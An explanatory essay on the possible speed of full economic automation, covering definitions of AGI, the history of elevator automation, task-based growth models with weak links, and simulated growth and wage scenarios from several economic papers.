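# How fast an entire economy could be automated: superintelligence-driven acceleration and gradual automation by sector

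## What full automation means and how its speed is measured

An economy is fully automated when machines do all the tasks that production needs, including physical ones. Farms, mines, building sites, design offices and management would run without human labour, though people might still choose to work. No country is close to this, and forecasts of when one might get there range from a few years to more than a century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about technology and institutions, and partly because forecasters use the same words for different events and measure speed in units that cannot be converted into one another.

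Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses this definition and argues that it includes physical work, because an AI able to do every remote job must already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and so could also run a robot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, define AGI less strictly, as AI that performs "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, which leaves open how much physical work counts. Small differences in wording can change forecasts a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

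Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The AI researchers who first adopted the term AGI expected it to lead to superintelligence but distinguished the two. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 Scientific American article by Musser, describes how everyday usage has since merged them. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI really mean superintelligence, and that AGI in the older sense arrived when machines began to use language.

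After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. Even if such a claim were correct, it would describe what a machine can do and leave open how much work machines are doing.

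### Automatable and automated: the elevator operator

A task is automatable when a machine could do it as well and as cheaply as a person, and automated when machines actually do it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the same distinction in defining transformative AI as AI that could do every economically valuable task better than humans and would "if implemented" replace human labour entirely.

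The economist James Bessen found that automation has eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, that of elevator operator, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017).

The architectural historian Lee Gray traced the development of automatic lifts in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington filed a patent for a lift that travelled to a chosen floor at the push of a button and stopped there by itself. Its circuit could serve only one passenger or party at a time, so it suited private houses but not office towers. In 1925 engineers at Otis, the lift manufacturer, addressed that limit by filing a design for a bank of operatorless lifts, in which one car answered each call and more cars came into service as demand rose. Another Otis design from that year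 could also run automatically, but it kept an operator in the car to press the floor buttons and work the doors. Gray reads this as reluctance to remove operators from large buildings.

Meanwhile, the number of elevator operators rose from about 13,000 in 1900 to 41,000 in 1920, 68,000 in 1930 and 97,000 in 1950, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Employment peaked a quarter of a century after Otis filed its design for an operatorless elevator, then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970.

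Habit and fear explain only part of that delay. Passengers still had to open the doors of the 1925 system by hand. The elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, whom The Health Care Blog quotes, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. (Houses had had push-button lifts for decades, so the 1950 date presumably refers to large commercial buildings.) Distrust and organised labour both contributed to the delay. Gray said in a podcast that Gizmodo quotes that early passengers walked in, looked for the operator and walked out again. A Chicago union representing 4,000 operators and starters opened a campaign against automatic lifts in 1953, according to a newspaper clipping in the Pessimists Archive.

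The cleaner measurement starts in 1950, when elevator doors, controls and scheduling all worked together. The number of elevator operators fell by about three-fifths over the next twenty years. It fell faster in some places, such as New York, where it went from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president's figures in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). Operating an elevator was a single, simple job, and building owners had good reason to save the wages.

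### Four steps to full automation

For a whole economy the path has four steps.

1. Capability: AI reaches human level.
2. Research: AI research, with AI doing more and more of it, carries the technology on to superintelligence.
3. Adoption: firms and regulators let AI do the work.
4. Construction: industry builds the robots, chips, power plants and factories that the work requires.

The capability will probably first exist inside the company that developed the system, and outsiders may not be able to confirm it immediately. If research becomes very fast because AI is improving AI, this is usually called an intelligence explosion. Full automation does not strictly require superintelligence. Binder assumes that AI never exceeds the human level and that no new technology appears, and still concludes that machines would end up doing all physical production.

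The elevator operator's story took place during adoption, or diffusion, which is the spread of a working technology through firms and sectors. How much diffusion will delay automation is one of the most important disagreements on the subject. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after adoption began. They also warn that AI may not follow that schedule, because software reaches users over existing networks; ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Binder goes much further and considers a few years of diffusion negligible compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive.

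Building the machinery for automation gets less attention than it deserves. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into capability, deployment and the onset of social transformation, with no separate stage for building machinery. But once AI can replace human thinking, machinery becomes the scarce input. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes this point with a growth model in which the AI share of output may rise sharply until the supply of computing power and robots limits production. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds energy supply, the electricity grid and cooling to the list of possible limits. Even Binder, who expects very fast growth eventually, thinks that if AGI arrived today the economy would need several years to double its production, because it has few autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more are also in short supply.

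The steps can overlap. Firms automate single tasks long before AI can do all of them, and companies build data centres for models that do not exist yet. An industrial explosion, meaning very rapid growth in physical output as automated factories build more factories and robots, could begin while AI research was still accelerating. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts this sequence, with physical growth slower at first. Adding up the estimates for each step would therefore overstate the total time.

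People more often make the opposite mistake of treating the date for one step as the date for the whole process. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast effects on output and jobs. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right. A few forecasts, including the scenario AI 2027, give dates for several steps.

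### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasters describe the speed of the change as an annual growth rate, a doubling time or a multiple over some period, which are three ways of expressing the same quantity. With growth that compounds once a year at rate r, output after n years is (1 + r)ⁿ times its starting level. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, because 1.047¹⁵ is about 2. Growing tenfold in 15 years requires 16.6% a year, and doubling every year requires 100%.

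| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.6 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 times |

Economic models often use continuous growth instead, where the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. The two conventions give similar figures at low rates but different ones at high rates. An economy that doubles every year has a growth rate of 100% in annual terms and 69.3% in continuous terms, so it helps to know which one a model reports.

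The top row of the table roughly matches current growth. World output took centuries to double for much of history and has lately doubled every 20 to 25 years, according to the host of Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. People in the AI industry have proposed the growth rates in nearly every other row. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects some of their figures: 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and output doubling every year in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas.

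Estimates in published economic studies vary even more widely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists estimates of the extra annual growth from AI ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. With baseline growth of 3% a year, the low estimate would shorten the economy's doubling time by about six months, and the high one would cut it to under two and a half years.

A one-off gain in output is different from a lasting increase in the growth rate. If AI makes an economy 1.5% larger after ten years than it would have been without AI, it has added about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth over that decade, and that boost can fade afterwards.

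### GDP and physical output

The percentage can refer to gross domestic product (GDP) or to physical output. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and real GDP corrects it for changes in prices. Forecasts of an industrial explosion usually track physical output, such as tons of steel, kilowatt-hours or numbers of robots. The two measures normally rise and fall together, but they can diverge when machine-made goods become very cheap.

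The reason lies in how statisticians add up unlike things. Real growth is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by the good's share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes it for consumption as

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where each s is a good's share of spending and each g is the growth in its quantity. A good that takes 20% of spending adds 0.2% to the total when its quantity rises by 1%.

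Suppose factory goods take 20% of spending and double in quantity every year, while everything else grows at 2%. Total growth is 0.2 × 100% plus 0.8 × 2%, or 21.6%. Now suppose the goods get so cheap that people run out of uses for more of them. If the quantity doubles while the price falls by three-quarters, spending on these goods halves. Once their share of spending falls to 2%, total growth is only about 4%, even though factory output still doubles every year, because that output now has less weight in the average.

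Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the point with an economy that produces only food, growing at 5% a year. Someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows at 1% a year. As people tire of extra food, they spend more and more on music, and real GDP growth falls towards 1%. Everyone has as much food as before, and music as well. An economy that keeps inventing new, slow-growing goods can therefore get richer while its measured growth declines.

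Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey found that US AI computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). Spending on it grew more slowly because each dollar bought more capacity than the year before.

Trammell's central case for a fully automated world is still GDP growth many orders of magnitude above today's. But Trammell gives about even odds that real GDP growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate, partly because something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, may come to take up most spending. Binder doesn't convert physical output to GDP, arguing that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built. That is reasonable for those questions, but physical output doesn't measure prosperity. Trammell gives the example that if the oceans turned into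 orange juice, we would have a great deal of free orange juice but no real economic explosion. A forecast that robots and steel will double every year is therefore compatible with a forecast of single-digit GDP growth.

### Two pictures of the transition

In the fast scenario, superintelligence follows soon after AGI and speeds up the later steps by designing better machines, directing the people who build them and putting any firm or country that delays at a severe disadvantage. In a typical forecast, from Forethought, AI-directed human workers first raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and robot factories then copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, machinery built at microscopic scale might allow the stock of physical labour to double in days or weeks.

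In the slow picture, cost, trust, law and construction limit how fast each sector changes, regardless of what the best laboratory system can do. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055. According to Cunningham's summary, the estimate assumes that firms find it profitable to automate only 23% of the tasks exposed to AI, and that AI use spreads among workers at historical rates.

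These two forecasts start from different premises. Forethought takes the full automation of cognitive work as given, while Penn Wharton projected the effects of generative AI and left out new products. Progress in AI since 2025 therefore counts more against Penn Wharton's numbers than against the view that automation will be gradual. Someone could accept that AGI will arrive by 2030 and still expect decades of gradual change, as happened with electricity. The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI can carry its own research on to superintelligence, and about how much of the time now needed for adoption and construction could be removed by more intelligence.

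## Growth theory: why the last tasks left to humans set the pace

Economists usually study automation with a task model, which treats production as many tasks that people or machines perform. The model shows how growth can stay modest while machines take over most tasks, then rise sharply as they get close to doing all of them. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists and AI optimists disagree about growth largely because economists take seriously the limit that the remaining tasks place on it.

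### Tasks as weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, use a version of the model to measure past automation and simulate the future. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued their paper in November 2026, after drafts in January and March whose numbers differ somewhat. In the model, a firm can perform each task with labour or with capital, such as machines and software, and it picks whichever is cheaper:

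output of task i = (capital's productivity at i × capital) + (labour's productivity at i × labour)

Within a task, then, machines can replace people completely. Replacing one task with another is much harder, because a car factory with a glut of windscreens still needs engines. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, production needs its tasks in fixed proportions. As long as σ is below 1, every task remains essential. With equally important tasks, total output is

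Y = [average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. When σ is below 1 the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a scarce task adds a large term and an abundant one adds almost nothing. An unlimited supply of one task brings its term down to zero, but total output stays finite. Jones and Tonetti call tasks of this kind weak links.

The evidence that σ is below 1 is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, which typically find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits, because firms in those studies could also change which tasks they automated. They also point out that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace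 other tasks, that share would probably have risen.

### A worked example

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/Yᵢ). If every task starts at 1, output is also 1. If machines then do a share s of the tasks for free and without limit, 1/Yᵢ falls to zero for those tasks, the average drops to 1 − s, and output rises to 1/(1 − s).

That assumes the workers who used to do the automated tasks stop working. If they move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and output rises to 1/(1 − s)² times its original level. For other values of σ, the exponent on 1/(1 − s) is σ/(1 − σ) if the displaced workers stop working and 1/(1 − σ) if they move.

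| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
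| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Suppose σ is 0.5, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and machines take over 2.5% of the original tasks each year. Automating the first half takes 20 years and quadruples output, which is growth of about 7% a year. Going from 90% to 95% takes only two years and also quadruples output, so the economy doubles each year. Once the last task is automated, output depends on the number of machines rather than on human labour, and machines can build more machines.

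Growth accelerates here because machines keep taking over tasks at the same pace even as fewer remain. If they took over 2% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth would stay at about 4%, and some tasks would always be left to humans. Whether growth jumps therefore depends on whether the last tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones. Real machines also cost money and are in limited supply, so actual gains would be smaller than those in the table.

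Growth can also be fast for a while before the last tasks are automated. In this example, automating 30% of tasks doubles output, which amounts to growth of 19% a year if it happens over four years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth may exceed 20% at the same level of automation. But such fast growth ends unless machines keep taking on new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti make the gains look much smaller by assuming that nobody changes jobs. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5. In their most striking example, AI does all cognitive work, which is a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, and GDP rises by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. If the displaced office workers doubled the labour available for the remaining jobs, and were as good at them as the people already there, the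 same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%, which is still small given infinite productivity in all cognitive work.

### Automating goods and automating ideas

In their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that bottlenecks may restrain growth in both research and ordinary production as AI automates them, but that full automation of both could make growth explosive.

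Consider production first. If machines do every task, output is proportional to the stock of capital, and the economy grows at

growth = (share of output invested ÷ capital-output ratio) − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti's simulations start from an investment share of 20%, a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output and depreciation of 5% a year. If full automation left all three unchanged, growth would be 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Investing half of all output would raise it to 15%. Removing every human bottleneck therefore makes rapid growth possible, but to achieve it the economy would also have to invest far more or get more output from its machines.

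Ideas add a second kind of feedback, since any number of factories can use the same design at once. If output pays for research and research raises output, a simple way to write the process is

dX/dt = gX^Φ

where X is the level of income (starting at 1), g is its initial growth rate and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. When Φ is 1, growth is steady. Above 1, the growth rate rises with income, and income reaches infinity after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years. With g at 4.2% and Φ at 2.06, which are Jones and Tonetti's values for an economy whose machines all improve like computers, that takes a little over 22 years. Nobody expects infinite income. The result means that growth would keep accelerating until it ran into some limit that the equation leaves out.

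The same weak-link logic applies to research. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of automated production, automated research, and both together. There are three related arguments for explosive growth. First, building machines can expand the workforce much faster than raising children. Second, a larger workforce also produces more ideas, so doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Third, rapid automation can cause a temporary surge in growth. Growth models often produce explosive growth by default once AI can replace people at most or all tasks, so objections tend to concern the models' assumptions rather than their mathematics.

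### Measuring past automation

To estimate how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines had taken over, which no statistical office records. They therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle perform, and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. On this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

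In theory, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

They also calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the capital and labour that go into it) up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have improved at only a third of the tasks, and the other two-thirds would have held back overall growth.

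Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation a "heroic measurement", and their finding depends heavily on it. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The choice of σ matters less. Even with σ at 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 57% of productivity growth. The method also covers only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, so it misses jobs that new technology created.

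### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

In the other simulation, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential task. Weak links still slow this explosion, which takes 40 years in the March simulation instead of the 22 that the simple equation gives. In a talk in May 2026, Jones presented newer results in which growth under this "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario reaches 13% by about 2040.

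Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks are ever automated. Growth explodes if machines take over everything, but if 3% of tasks stay human for ever, it eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation the two paths look the same for 75 years, so during that time it would be almost impossible to tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

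The long-run result is also fragile. The March draft sets σ at 0.3 and puts the feedback Φ at 0.95 for an economy that continues past patterns, just below the threshold for an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's January draft set σ at 0.5 and put Φ above the threshold. The forecasts for coming decades changed much less, with the gain in output by 2060 falling from 19% in the January draft to 13% in the March draft.

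The speed of automation affects growth in those decades more than σ does. With a stable labour share, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to annual growth, where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical rate of 1.7% and a σ of 0.3, automation adds 2.4 percentage points. Raising σ to 0.5 increases this to 3.4 points, and raising x to the computer industry's rate increases it to 6.

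*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to the paper, focuses on this rate. It argues that AI became general enough to transfer learning between tasks only about a decade ago, too recently to show up in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the sector. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes and sitting up with patients with dementia for at least several more decades. The reply predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. After that, σ would no longer matter much, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy.

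This is a fair objection to projecting the past forward, since no earlier machine could learn a new job the way a person does. But the objection also relies on an extrapolation, from rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation will be badly wrong if general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, but its pace of growth will look about right if the automation of physical work lags for decades, even with superhuman AI.

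### When no bottleneck is left

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what an economy looks like after AGI and distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work must either expand as the economy grows or become infinitely valuable; food, energy, logistics and science are likely examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without its price rising out of control; crafts, literature and hospitality might be examples.

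Two premises do most of the work. Some finite amount of computing power can perform every task, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. If people alone did some bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its value would rise until it paid to put computers on it. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

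Y = A × (computing power + the computing power that human work saves)

with A a constant. Before AGI, people and computers multiply each other's output, and a shortage of people holds everything back. After it, their contributions simply add up, so output can grow as fast as computing power does. Wages stay positive, but they cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

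The theorem describes an end state but not when it would arrive. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ calculations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By those estimates, today's computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much processing as a brain does, computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, even at the lower estimate for a brain. Better algorithms could greatly reduce that requirement.

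Restrepo also finds that automating science produces sustained but not explosive growth, largely because computing power in the model grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output. If higher output paid for more chips, the feedback that Aghion and colleagues studied would return.

Binder replies to the bottleneck argument without assuming full automation. If people must still handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Binder expects that someone will probably have automated the last tasks by then.

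The figure of 20 assumes no substitution between tasks (σ = 0). Each unit of output then needs a fixed amount of the human task, so 20 times the workers allow 20 times the output. This is cautious, since the table above gives 72 times at σ = 0.3 and 400 times at σ = 0.5. Binder's claim depends much more on workers being able to move to the remaining task, because at σ = 0 output would not grow if they couldn't. It also assumes that the last task uses a twentieth of the workforce and that former accountants and drivers could do it about as well as the people doing it now. That seems plausible for carrying and cleaning, but less so for surgery or electrical work.

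The weak-link model and Binder's reply are compatible, since both allow output to grow many times over by the time machines do 95% of the work. But at the rates Jones and Tonetti measured, going from 81% to 95% would take almost 80 years, or a little over 30 at the computer industry's pace.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that this can produce explosive growth in a textbook growth model. They argue that growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to all hold, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They have bet money on their view. The objection that full automation would leave no bottleneck tasks answers only some of their points.

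The reply takes for granted the first assumption, that automation is fast across the whole economy. An economy with no human tasks left has already gone through the automation that Moll and Imas expect to be slow, and growth theory cannot settle how long that takes.

People must also keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Moll and Imas see three threats to this spending: messy jobs that resist automation, scarce physical inputs, and goods that people value for the human relationship involved. Full automation removes the first threat by definition, but it doesn't create more land or ore. Better machines may not help with the third threat either. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that as commodities become cheap, a growing share of spending will go to a "relational sector", where the person providing the service is part of what the customer is buying. Imas compares this with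 the shift that moved 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth so much. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked empathy, and an AI therapist that was always available and never tired might win over most patients. This argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, but weaker for a wedding singer or a football match, where a perfect machine performance would be a different product. If spending does move to such services, they could hold down measured GDP growth, as the string quartets did in Trammell's example. Binder accepts that human services will become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but notes that this would not stop factories from multiplying.

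Growth also requires firms to invest and someone to buy what they produce. Full automation makes finding buyers harder in one respect, because wages shrink as a share of income. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns that large-scale automation would raise the share of output going to investment and could leave AI developers with too small a consumer market to reward innovation. In the growth formula for a fully automated economy, for example, moving from 3% growth to 15% meant raising investment from a fifth of output to half. Binder thinks the owners of machines would reinvest most of their output anyway to keep up with competitors. They could sell machines to one another for a long time, though presumably they would eventually want some use for them.

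The fourth assumption, that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value, has little to do with whether humans still have tasks to do. Weak links make these attacks more dangerous because, as Jones notes, an economy that needs every link gains little from strengthening one but can lose a great deal when one breaks. A malicious user with a superhuman programming system could attack the financial system long before the benefits of automation had spread.

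Finally, Moll and Imas list explosive technological progress from automated research. Full automation would make this more likely, since no research step would need a human. It would also make such progress less necessary for fast growth, because an automated economy that invested half its output could grow at 15% a year with no new ideas. Research matters more while people still do some of the work, because automating the remaining tasks requires new inventions.

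## Simulations of growth under slow and fast automation

Economists' simulations of task models produce growth rates ranging from about 2% to 30% a year. Much of that spread reflects different assumptions about how fast automation will happen. A simulation that assumes a pace of automation shows what would follow from that pace, but gives no evidence that it will occur. Four recent models differ in how much they assume about the pace.

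### Full automation in 20 years or in five

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially, much as computing power has. If there is a limit to how much computation human tasks require, machines can do all of them by a definite date; otherwise, they never finish automating them. The model focuses on cognitive tasks, although Korinek and Suh argue that computation is a major constraint on physical tasks too.

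Korinek and Suh set the limit so that full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another. These timelines come from an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes the exercise as scenario planning under profound uncertainty. The model takes the timeline as given and calculates investment, output and wages.

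If machines instead take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year. After full automation, growth settles at 18%, which doubles output about every four years. The formula is

growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − discount rate) ÷ η

where the discount rate measures how much households prefer to consume now rather than later, and η how strongly they prefer steady consumption. Korinek and Suh's values give (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2, or 0.18. The answer is the same whether automation took five years or 20, because the formula has no timeline in it. It depends heavily on how productive machines are. If a unit of capital produced 0.25 units of output a year instead of 0.50, growth would be only 5.5%. The 18% also requires the economy to invest 56% of its output, nearly three times the share in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

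The timeline matters more for wages. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, because displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks and human labour stops being scarce. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

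All these scenarios assume that firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it at lower cost. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption in two extensions. When machines suddenly become able to do a large group of tasks, people keep doing many of them until firms have built enough of the right equipment, such as computers. Society may also reserve some jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people. If a government in the 20-year scenario begins to slow automation in year 14 to maximise wage growth, wages keep rising, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have produced.

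Further extensions have opposite effects on growth. A resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, eventually stops growth even if it earns only 10% of income. In one simulation, automated research makes output infinite shortly after the tenth year. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but do not combine them in one model.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a much shorter period, simulating the US economy month by month until the start of 2030. The AI company Anthropic's research institute published the working paper in September 2026. It divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers) and all others, whose work AI does not affect in the model.

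A scenario consists mainly of five inputs: how many tasks AI can do or help with, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity when they do, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new human tasks appear for each task automated. Two more inputs describe how easily displaced workers find other jobs. The model then solves for output, wages, investment and unemployment.

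| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Human tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
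| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

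Even the growth in the middle column would be unusual. During the dot-com boom, American growth peaked at 4.7%, in 1999. In a survey of US adults that accompanies the paper, the median answers imply an economy close to this middle scenario.

The gain in productivity is roughly

labour's share of income × tasks within reach × share of those done with AI × gain per task

For the extreme scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, where 0.8 is the log gain per task. The exact solution is 13.4%. GDP rises by much more because AI makes capital more profitable, which attracts investment.

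The effect of AI on GDP and wages depends heavily on how readily the economy can add capital. With the same AI, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21% if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, and by 43% if investors supply unlimited capital at today's return. The average wage ends up 9% lower than it would have been without AI in the first case, and 10% higher in the second.

In the extreme scenario, people still do about 57% of today's cognitive work, along with all the work in other occupations. AI can affect about four-fifths of cognitive work by 2030, but people and firms use it for only 60% of that, or just under half of all cognitive work. In a tenth of those cases, AI helps a worker who still does the task, and in the rest it does the task instead of the worker. Cognitive employment falls by only 21.5% because many displaced workers move to cognitive tasks that AI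 has not taken over.

Korinek and colleagues considered both the rapid uptake of language models and the slower spread of earlier technologies when they chose 60%. The figure is a judgement and could be too high or too low.

The 32% gain is larger than the one in Jones and Tonetti's example of infinitely productive cognitive work, because here the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 instead of 0.3, workers can move, and the capital stock grows by more than half.

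The 15.4% is a continuous rate, equivalent to 16.6% annual growth, and would double the economy every four and a half years if it lasted. In this model it probably would not last, because much of the growth comes from AI spreading through cognitive work, and eventually there would be none left to take over. To keep up that pace, machines would also have to start doing the physical work.

### Robots and research left out

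Korinek and colleagues say they stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. The omission is reasonable over three and a half years, but it prevents the model from describing full automation. The model may also leave out an effect of its own results, since firms would have a much stronger reason to buy robots if wages for electricians and builders rose by a third because their work had become the bottleneck.

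The division between the two kinds of occupation is also coarse. Nursing counts as cognitive, so the model assumes that AI will be able to do all of a nurse's work in the long run. But Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, gives bathing a patient as an example of a task that AI cannot do.

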